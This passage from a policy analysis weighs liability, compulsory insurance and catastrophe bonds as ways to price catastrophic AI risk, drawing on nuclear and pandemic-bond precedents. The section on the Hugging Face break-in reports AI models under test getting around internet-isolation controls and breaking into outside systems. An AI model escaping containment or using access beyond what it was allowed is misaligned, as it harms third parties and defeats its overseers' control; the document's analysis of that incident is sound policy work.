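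### Whether courts could make such awards

A $340bn award would take two thirds of what a $500bn developer owns, and a developer worth $100bn could not pay it. The award grows with the risk. If the chance of a compensable case is 1 percent, the $500bn developer's expected loss is at most $5bn, which is enough to price about 1.5 risk units. Even if such a case were certain every year, the limit would be 147 units. The AI Futures Project and Christiano put the danger of a full-speed race at hundreds of thousands of units. Weil's remedy can therefore price the risk from a fairly safe developer but not from a very dangerous one.

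Someone also has to prove what might have happened. Weil expects each side to bring experts and the jury to settle on a number, as juries already do for pain and suffering. The jury would estimate the risk the developer should have seen in this particular system when it decided to train or release it, not the general chance that AI destroys the world. The way the system failed would be evidence of what the developer should have seen. Weil argues that jury errors are acceptable as long as they don't lean consistently in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

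Insolvency weakens that argument. If half of juries would award $680bn and the other half nothing, the average award is the correct $340bn, but the developer with $500bn can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay $250bn on average. The more juries disagree, the less such a developer expects to pay. Optimism also weakens the incentive, as it does under a tax on actual harm. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent will count the $340bn award as an expected cost of $0.34bn instead of $3.4bn.

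According to Weil's summary of his paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not happen. He thinks judges could change both practices, but that legislatures are more likely to. Legislatures could also act before the first accident, whereas judges have to wait for a case. The constitutional limit on punitive damages is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. At nine times the compensation, an award of $340bn would require nearly $38bn of actual damage. An accident that did $100m of damage would support an award of only $0.9bn, about a quarter of 1 percent of the amount given by the formula.

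Finally, the scheme depends on a warning accident happening before the catastrophe. Weil concedes that it wouldn't work very well if developers expected such accidents to be rare. A lawsuit can also easily last longer than the 18 months that the AI Futures Project allows for a full-speed takeoff, so a developer that caused a serious accident in the third month might never face a verdict.

Ramakrishnan's strongest criticism of his own field is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm, even though society depends on them to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer failed to look for the harm or to hire independent evaluators, and make directors personally liable after some catastrophes. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers before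 harm occurs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 was roughly the kind that Weil's proposal requires. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that several of the company's models were taking internal cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards, and that the main one was an unreleased research model. The models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test problem.

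A victim would probably sue for negligence, because the main American law against hacking requires intent and no human at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that OpenAI's conduct begins to look like a failure of reasonable care, because it chose to switch off safety filters and run models with offensive abilities in a badly contained environment. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added evidence for that view, reporting that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes strict liability, under which the victim would not have to prove negligence.

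The losses a court could count are the ordinary costs of rebuilding computers, replacing passwords and keys, and paying outside investigators. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that Hugging Face found the software it distributes clean, but had not finished checking whether the intruders had exposed its customers' data. Even the ordinary costs might be hard to recover, because negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and damage to property. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend it to economic harm when a model behaves much as a criminal would.

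Under Weil's proposal, most of the bill would be for the wider risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that Hugging Face lost $20m, and that OpenAI's testing created one risk unit and had a 50 percent chance of causing an accident like this one. The punitive award would be $6.8bn, 340 times the compensation. Limiting it to nine times the compensation would reduce it to $180m. Without that limit, the formula would give $68m if the jury believed the tests had created a hundredth of a unit, and $6.8 trillion if it believed they had created 1,000 units.

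Both sides would have material for their experts. The plaintiff could quote Christiano's view that the attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt. OpenAI could quote a Hugging Face employee on the technical investigation, who told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. TechSpot reports that some security researchers blame human error in setting up the test. Such an error would help prove negligence but might suggest a smaller risk of catastrophe.

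So far no court has had to choose between them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to give $100m of computing power to people building cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that neither demand is a lawsuit. A victim can have good commercial reasons not to sue a powerful company in its own industry. If victims settle for less than their losses, or for nothing, developers will expect to pay less for the next accident.

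### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal statute that makes AI developers liable for catastrophes, so the states' general tort law applies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) cites law professor Ryan Calo's view that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. OpenAI already faces a dozen lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. Ramakrishnan cites several complaints alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week.

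To make such cases easier to bring, he proposes that a jury could infer negligence, without further proof, if a model does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The rule would apply to escapes from internal tests, which product liability does not cover because the developer hasn't sold anything. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face break-in, so a lawsuit by the states remains possible even if Hugging Face never sues.

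California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to have safety protocols for catastrophic risks. Neither law sets a price on harm, but both could affect a negligence case, because a developer that had ignored its own published protocol would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful.

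The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but it does not compensate companies for business losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It also does not make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened.

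## Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Compulsory insurance makes AI developers pay an annual premium for the risk of a lawsuit that might otherwise seem remote. This gives them a reason to make a disaster less likely, even if they could never pay for one themselves.

### How an insurer arrives at a premium

A premium covers the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of the capital it holds to pay unusually large claims. Suppose a developer buys a $20bn policy and has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses up all of it. The expected loss is $200m a year. Premiums of that size would cover little of the claim if the accident came early, so the insurer also keeps capital in reserve. If it covers many other unrelated risks, it might set aside $5bn for this policy. If investors want an extra 7 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs the insurer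 $350m a year. With $50m of expenses, the annual premium comes to $600m, or three times the expected loss.

An insurer that covered only AI developers would have no unrelated business to help cover a loss. If it had to set aside the full $20bn, the capital would cost $1.4bn and the premium would be $1.65bn, although the developer would be no more dangerous. Real prices vary just as widely. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit a year. Insurers told him that cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6 to 10 percent. At those rates, a $20bn policy would cost $1.2bn to $2bn a year, assuming an insurer would sell one.

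The premium acts as a price on risk only if it falls when the developer becomes safer. The table shows what two developers would save each year by halving the 1 percent chance of a $20bn accident.

| | Developer worth $1bn | Developer worth $500bn |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5m | $100m |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | $0 |
| Full cover at three times the expected loss | $300m | $300m |

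Halving the risk prevents $100m of expected harm. Without insurance, the small developer ignores most of that harm because it can lose only $1bn. A flat premium is worse because neither developer then gains anything by being careful. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. If the premium rises and falls with the risk, both developers have more reason to be careful than the harm alone would justify, as long as no accident can cost more than $20bn.

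For larger disasters, the $20bn limit on payouts keeps the premium low. One risk unit adds at most a millionth of that limit, or $20,000, to the insurer's expected payments. At the same multiple of expected payments, the developer pays $60,000 per unit, compared with $3.4bn under a risk charge that counts only American lives.

### What the policy leaves out and what the insurer checks

Exclusions can leave some catastrophic risks unpriced. According to Trout, existing policies are almost certain to exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer with such a policy pays no extra premium for a model that is better at attacking power grids.

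To offer careful developers a discount, an insurer has to identify them, which usually means inspecting developers. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer once monitored. An insurer can also refuse to cover developers that lack a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with companies that let staff log in with only a password. A deductible keeps some of the developer's own money at stake by making it pay part of each loss.

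Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of relying on insurance for AI safety, doubt that insurers could tell safer AI developers from riskier ones. They argue that cyber insurers struggle to price each client's security and rely heavily on its size and sector. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that a premium based on size would still discourage developers from deploying too much too fast, and that insurers could require specific safeguards without pricing each one. But taking more care would barely lower a premium based on size, so nearly all the pressure to be careful would have to come from the insurer's conditions.

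### The American nuclear scheme

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build plants because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 placed liability for accidents on the operators, required them to carry insurance and promised federal help with losses above that coverage. In exchange, insurers pooled their resources in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory liability insurance.

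*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the first layer of cover, which the insurers provide, at about $500m. The nuclear industry provides a second layer of about $13bn, which its members pay into only after an accident, through retrospective premiums. If a meltdown did $5bn of damage, the insurers would pay $0.5bn and the operators would share the other $4.5bn, including those whose own reactors had run perfectly. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in the safety of all the others.

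*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act also caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the nuclear industry can obtain. At their present size, the two layers would leave $86.5bn uncovered after an accident that did $100bn of damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* assigns such losses to the government. At first the government formally promised to indemnify operators for an essentially flat fee. Trout says the government phased out this programme in favour of more pooling by the industry, because operators who count on a rescue may take less care. Still, no government could easily refuse to help the victims of a meltdown.

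European countries have a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the three tiers of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability: at least €700m from private insurance, €500m from the country concerned and €300m from the member states together. It predicts disputes if governments copy the scheme for AI, because they would have to define which "AI incident" triggers payment, and such an incident is harder to recognise than a release of radiation.

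### Whether insurers made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. Their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's mostly private safety index.

Evidence also suggests that the insurers judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's best-known estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The 1981 study may have overstated the accident rate the insurers expected, because an insurer that charges three times its expected loss appears to expect accidents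 three times as often as it does. Unless the study corrected for this, the insurers' true estimate might have been once in 1,200 reactor-years, which is still far more often than the government estimated.

These findings show that the insurers could measure risk, but not that they reduced it. There is better evidence of influence by the industry's own bodies. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sending the utility's board and the government regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored.

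It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance, because the government regulator was inspecting the same plants and an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. The insurers also never took on much of the risk. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover now than it did in 1957. Reactor designs also changed slowly, as aashishreddy points out, so the insurers had time to learn how they fail, whereas frontier models change within months.

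### Trout's proposal for AI

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers would define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the people and infrastructure affected. The break-in at Hugging Face might count, depending on the thresholds.

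For these events, developers' liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability would mean that victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or business customers. This would reduce litigation and keep one accident from triggering claims on several companies' policies at once, so insurers could offer the developer more cover. The limit would keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that a limit far above $200bn would lead developers to do less without making them more careful.

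Developers would have to insure this liability. Trout's main reason is that they cannot pay for the largest accidents themselves. He also worries that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they hesitate least. A compulsory premium makes them pay according to the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own, much as an advance tax does. A mandate also stops the safest developers from leaving the pool when they think their premium is too high. Their departure would raise premiums for everyone else.

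The limit is the weakest part of the plan. When a risk falls on everyone alive, a price should perhaps make developers do less. Private insurers could not cover $200bn either. Trout expects the government to reinsure or indemnify what they cannot cover, so the public would carry most of the risk of a very large accident. Unless the government charged for that protection according to risk, it would recreate the flat premium on a larger scale.

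### When insurance makes accidents more likely

In a 2024 paper, Trout was confident that insurers of AI catastrophes would promote safety. In a 2025 article, he examined more carefully when they do. Insurance always weakens the policyholder's own reason to take care, so it improves safety only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for that. Trout argues that they can do so only if something else was already keeping care too low, such as too few assets to pay for the harm, a race for market share or overconfidence. An insurer can't improve the safety of a company that already bears the full cost of its accidents and judges their risk correctly.

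The record is mixed.

| Type of cover | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks | Harm appears to have fallen | Large losses made it worthwhile to check and price each site |
| Frequent small pollution | Harm rose in some studies and fell slightly in others | Single losses were too small to justify much effort |
| Cyberattacks | Insurers made money but sometimes helped clients avoid liability instead of harm | Legal manoeuvres can cost less than better security |
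| Kidnapping | Cover may attract kidnappers | They expect a larger ransom |
| Asbestos | Claims arrived decades after exposure | Premiums could not reflect the danger in time |
| Terrorism before September 2001 | Insurers charged nothing extra, then withdrew or raised prices steeply | They had not foreseen an attack on that scale |

Trout concludes that insurers handle a danger fairly well once they know it exists, even with little data, and fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 without great trouble. Insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. After the attacks of September 2001, the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. An AI takeover counts as a known danger because many people have now thought about it, but the particular way it would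 happen may be unforeseen. Trout would therefore require insurers to search systematically for new threats.

Insurers make the most effort to prevent losses when they have a lot of money at stake with a few large policyholders. Mutuals have the best record, because their policyholders profit from fewer losses. A monopoly also helps, because an insurer with competitors may pay for safety research that they then use to win its customers. But Trout adds an exception for negligence law, under which courts usually judge a company by the practice of its industry. A monopoly insurer could then save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low, whereas under strict liability it would have to reduce accidents to save money.

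Trout finds that frontier AI developers' lack of assets matters less than he had assumed in 2024. He judges that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20bn liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that smaller developers might not survive it. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenues when he wrote were a small fraction of those reported in 2026. He thinks the race for market share, founders' optimism and the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research do more than lack of assets to reduce developers' care.

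He compares two mandates. A poor one would make many companies carry about $100m of cover each for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for the business, learn from losses and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The better mandate would require only the few leading developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. It would require at least about $2bn of cover, forbid the usual exclusions and accept only financially strong insurers. It would also bar developers from using a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because a captive has no reason to contradict the parent's optimism.

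Trout expects few insurers, if any, to offer more than about $500m of such cover on their own. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the developers don't. The developers could lend engineers to the mutual to help it assess risk.

A mutual of AI developers would be less secure than the nuclear industry scheme it is modelled on. If five developers promised to share a $13bn layer of cover, each would owe $2.6bn after a disaster at any one of them. The same disaster might frighten away the investors on whom all five depend, leaving the developers least able to pay when victims needed the money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.), which supports a mutual, warns that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a market crash.

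The premium might also be too small to slow a race. Trout thinks other forces matter more than a shortage of assets. He doubts, for example, that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. If he is right, a $600m premium would hardly change their behaviour either. It is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue, and earlier in the worked example a developer expected to gain $100bn by skipping safety tests. An insurer could still stop a dangerous project by refusing to cover it, since the developer could not lawfully operate without cover. The insurer would then act more like a private licensing agency than a seller setting a price. Trout himself works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would probably benefit from a mandate, though it did not fund the 2025 article.

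### What insurers offer now

Most insurers have taken on AI risk without deciding to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, which means policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and other liabilities that neither mention AI nor exclude it. When such wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to side with the policyholder. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five in another survey claimed to have mature controls on autonomous agents.

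Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 Verisk, a supplier of standard insurance wording, was preparing exclusions that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber policies now include security failures caused by AI and fraud that uses faked voices or video. These products mostly protect businesses that build or use AI applications, and do little to make frontier developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

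Insurers do not yet offer billions of dollars of cover per company for AI agents, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that they could by 2030 if they share data on incidents and agree on standards. Even then, private capacity would reach its limit in the low tens of billions. Trout's earlier figures help explain why. The largest single policies in any industry are in the low billions, and he found no sign that any company's policies add up to more than $20bn. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, but by his rough estimate it supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, which leaves only two to four cents for each dollar insured.

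Insurers need little capital when losses are unrelated, as with a fire in one city and a car crash in another. AI losses could arrive together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. A single defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day. For larger disasters, the paper proposes adding an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds and finally the government. It also proposes that the government share summary results from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which private insurers could not run themselves.

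### Insurers in place of auditors

The strongest political rival to compulsory insurance is a system in which developers hire private verifiers, which Weil considers prone to leniency. Supporters often point out that manufacturers also choose and pay Underwriters Laboratories, the American body that certifies electrical products. Weil answers that fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they were paying for the fires. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers, who therefore demand honest tests. The victims of an AI attack may never have been the developer's customers.

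Weil thinks compulsory insurance would require less of the government, which would set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent, while insurers would hire the AI experts. Each policy would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business, so ordinary updates would not need a new contract. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Weil answers the objection that nobody has the data to price such policies by citing insurers that covered satellites before any had been lost and reactors before any had melted down. Insurers charge more when they have little evidence, which gives developers a reason to let outsiders examine their models.

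He relies on competition to keep those prices accurate, since an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. But according to Trout, insurers entering a new market often underprice to win customers and gather data. Because catastrophes are rare, the mistake may not become apparent for years. In the meantime, a developer can shop for the most lenient insurer, just as it could shop for the most lenient verifier. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, but no competitor would undercut it if it charged too much.

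Weil wants public oversight to continue for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. That oversight would require expertise, and he turned to insurers because that expertise is scarce. He still offers two more arguments for insurance. The first is that stronger containment, protection against theft and closer monitoring of agents reduce both ordinary claims and the worst dangers. He sees the failures at Hugging Face as an example of this overlap. The overlap is incomplete, though, because an insurer has little reason to pay for research that would help only in an AI takeover. The second is that developers could share liability for a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as nuclear reactor operators do.

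The legislation Weil discusses would create verifiers without requiring insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, as he describes it, offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Connecticut's pilot gives certified companies some help in court but not full immunity, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

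Weil says that Congress could add insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a single amendment. But if the amendment set only a minimum amount of cover, a developer could comply with a policy from its own captive insurer that excluded every catastrophe.

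## Catastrophe bonds and the pandemic bond precedent

Catastrophe bonds can pay for losses too large for ordinary insurers. Investors, such as specialist funds and pension funds, put up the money and earn a high return for risking it. Insurers have used these bonds for decades to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. In Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026), a fund manager expected sales of about $24bn in 2026.

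### How the bond works

The sponsor, the party that wants protection, signs a contract with a special-purpose company that exists only to hold the money for the bond. The German insurer Allianz, for example, arranged €250m of cover against European windstorms through an Irish company named Blue Sky Re. The company sells notes to investors and puts the proceeds into safe assets, which serve as collateral. Every year the sponsor pays the spread, a percentage of the sum covered. Investors receive a coupon consisting of the spread and the interest on the collateral. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract (the trigger), the company hands some or all of the collateral to the sponsor. Otherwise investors get their principal back at the end of the term, often after two or three years.

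Suppose developer A sponsors a $500m bond with a 6 percent spread, and there is a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that uses up all the collateral. A pays $30m a year for an expected payout of $10m a year. An investor with $100m in the bond collects $6m a year on top of ordinary interest and expects to lose $2m a year. The other $4m compensates the investor for the risk of losing the whole $100m and for the possibility that the true chance of disaster might be higher than 2 percent.

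Outsiders can see only the 6 percent spread. To work out the 2 percent probability, they have to divide the spread by the investors' markup, the ratio of the spread to the expected loss. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, put the markup on past bonds at roughly two to five, with higher figures for new or poorly modelled risks.

| Investors' markup | Yearly chance of disaster implied by a 6 percent spread |
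|---|---|
| 2 times | 3% |
| 3 times | 2% |
| 5 times | 1.2% |

Specialist firms separately estimate the probability of storms, and their models have been tested against experience. A banker quoted by GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, says the losses predicted in bond documents have roughly matched actual payouts over the market's life. There is no comparable record of predictions and payouts for AI catastrophes.

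Because the collateral is already in place, A would receive the $500m even if the disaster ruined every insurer. This protection is expensive because investors must put up the full payout in advance. The insurer in the earlier example held $5bn in reserve for a $20bn policy, but a bond would need the full $20bn, which is most of what catastrophe bonds raise worldwide in a year.

### Triggers and basis risk

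The choice of trigger determines how quickly the bond pays and how well the payment matches the harm. A sponsor could base the trigger on its own losses, its whole industry's losses, or a physical or technical measurement (a parametric trigger).

| Trigger | Invented example | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | Courts order A to pay more than $1bn | Slow, because courts must first decide the claims | A has less reason to keep its losses down |
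| Industry losses | AI accidents cost all developers more than $10bn | Depends on how fast someone can add up the losses | A may lose heavily when other developers don't |
| Measured parameter | An AI takes over more than 1,000 computers | Days or weeks | The measurement may not reflect the harm |

The gap between the trigger and the harm is called basis risk. Suppose one of A's agents corrupts hospital records and causes $3bn of damage, but never copies itself to another computer. If the courts hold A liable, the bond based on A's losses pays, while the other two bonds pay nothing. If the agent instead spreads to 5,000 computers and does nothing there, the parametric bond pays $500m for very little harm.

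Parametric triggers work best when the measurement is immediate and closely tied to the damage. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when a Caribbean insurance fund based its payments broadly on the earthquake's strength and could announce a payout within hours. Pandemics are harder to model, partly because their course depends on how people behave.

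### The World Bank's bond of 2017

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, and international help came too late. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, wanted money ready before the next outbreak. The Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility and, in June 2017, sold $320m of three-year bonds to support it. It also arranged $105m of swaps, contracts that paid out on the same terms. According to World Bank (2017), investors wanted far more of the bonds than the Bank had to sell. The probabilities in the table come from the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, as reported in *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in the bond directory of the trade publication Artemis.

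| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Coupon above LIBOR, then the benchmark interest rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Modelled chance of a payout | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of principal | All principal |

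Donors paid the premiums, so poor countries got the cover for free. Artemis gives premium rates of 6.9 and 11.5 percent, slightly above the published coupon margins. At those rates, premiums on the bonds and swaps together come to about $36m a year, the same figure a Bank official gave in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*.

The prospectus was 386 pages long. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists several conditions that a coronavirus outbreak had to meet at the same time to trigger a payout. At least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak started. There had to be at least 250 cases on a rolling count and 250 deaths in the countries covered, with at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. More than 20 percent of reported cases had to be confirmed, and the number of cases had to be growing exponentially. AIR Worldwide checked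 the conditions using World Health Organization data.

### Ebola and Covid-19

Ebola broke out again in 2018, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and eventually killed almost 2,300 people. By December, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30 percent payout from Class B, and by the following June they had passed the level for 60 percent, worth $90m from the bonds and swaps. But the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country. Only a few people died after the virus reached Uganda, so the bonds never paid for Ebola. The Bank had wanted automatic triggers to keep politics out of the decision, but responders instead got money from a separate cash fund that a committee could spend at its discretion. That fund provided $61.4m for two Congolese outbreaks.

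Under the bond's terms, Covid-19 began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. AIR's first calculation showed that cases weren't growing fast enough to meet the growth condition. The formula also covered middle-income countries, and Artemis suggests that China's falling case numbers may have held down the result. The second calculation, dated April 16, showed that the condition had first been met on March 31. By April 16, the World Health Organization had been calling the outbreak a pandemic for five weeks, and almost 150,000 people had died.

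The bonds and swaps paid the maximum for a coronavirus, $195.84m. On April 27 the facility divided the money among 64 of the poorest countries, giving each between $1m and $15m. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) says that countries waited until mid-May for payments. The last transfers took until the end of September.

Such a delay matters a great deal when the money is meant to contain an outbreak. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that responding to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5m in the first month, $71m three months later and $490m a month after that. In response to complaints of slowness, the Bank said that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the world's total, when the bonds triggered. However, many of those countries had a limited ability to find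 and record cases.

### Whether the bond was worth its price

The Bank puts the total premiums at $107.2m, while *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* (Clarke 2020) gives $115m. The payout was well above either figure. But insurance that pays out was not necessarily a good purchase, as the Center for Global Development points out, so a fairer test is to compare the premiums with the payout donors could expect in 2017. If AIR's estimates are annual, as such figures usually are, the expected payout over three years was about $64m. The premiums were then about 1.7 times the expected payout, slightly below the usual range for catastrophe bonds. If AIR's model was roughly right, this supports the Bank's claim that the price was low for the market.

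The stronger criticism is that the Bank didn't need insurance at all. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the Bank's purchase to "me insuring my toaster" in an email reported in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020). The Bank could borrow cheaply and had billions in emergency funds. It later planned to spend $160bn on Covid-19 over 15 months, about 800 times what the bonds and swaps paid. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, objected that the Bank had attracted investors by making payouts unlikely. In an article excerpted in One Health Initiative's *Pandemic bonds* (2019), she argued for spending on disease surveillance instead, citing the Bank's own estimates that investment in public health systems returns 25 to 88 percent a year. Brim and Wenham (2019) argued in *Pandemic emergency financing facility* that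 the scheme served private interests at the expense of health security.

Mukesh Chawla, who coordinated the facility, said in 2019 that it "has been operating the way it was designed to operate". Kim later said the sum was the most the Bank could raise at the time. Morton Lane, a specialist in these bonds quoted in Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds*, argued that critics wrongly assumed the Bank could always borrow cheaply after a disaster. The risk that it couldn't is a good reason to set money aside, although the Bank did find the money in 2020. Clarke would have kept the scheme but made the trigger simpler and much earlier. Such cover would cost more, and Clarke accepted that it would sometimes pay for outbreaks that fizzled out.

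According to KFF's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the Bank had been working on a second version and had planned to start marketing it around May 2020, but a spokesperson said in July that there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0".

### Bonds for AI catastrophes

Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. The bonds' collateral would pay for harm from specified disasters, such as an AI attack that damages the power grid. Developers could buy this cover voluntarily, or regulators could require a minimum amount as a licence condition.

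Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rose or fell with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. Without the surcharge, a developer that locked in its spread for three years would gain nothing by becoming safer during that time. The index would require developers to give outside auditors access and to publish measurements of their risks.

Reti and Weil suggest three possible triggers: damages awarded by a court, total AI losses across the industry, or a measurable event such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. They recognise that an industry-wide trigger would weaken each developer's incentive to be safe. They also consider combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

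To set the price, they assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and add four to six times that amount, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m would support roughly $350m to $500m of collateral. They think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

Summers's objection to the pandemic bond also applies to AI bonds at their initial size. Each developer would get at most $100m of cover, which OpenAI takes in about every half a day at the annual rate of nearly $70bn that Axios reported in September 2026. Larger bonds would make more sense for developers because, unlike the World Bank, they couldn't count on being able to borrow after a catastrophe. The incentive to reduce risk would also be small, as with capped insurance. Even if a $500m bond were priced at seven times the expected loss, one risk unit would add only $3,500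 a year to its cost. If the surcharge covered the whole range from 10 to 14 percent, a developer with $100m of cover could save at most $4m a year by moving from the worst rating to the best.

### What the price would reveal

Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, their refusal would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. That is possible, but investors might also refuse because they couldn't understand the risk, distrusted the trigger's wording or expected to lose money elsewhere at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that developers know much more about the risk than investors do, so a bond would still require costly outside assessment before its price could reveal much.

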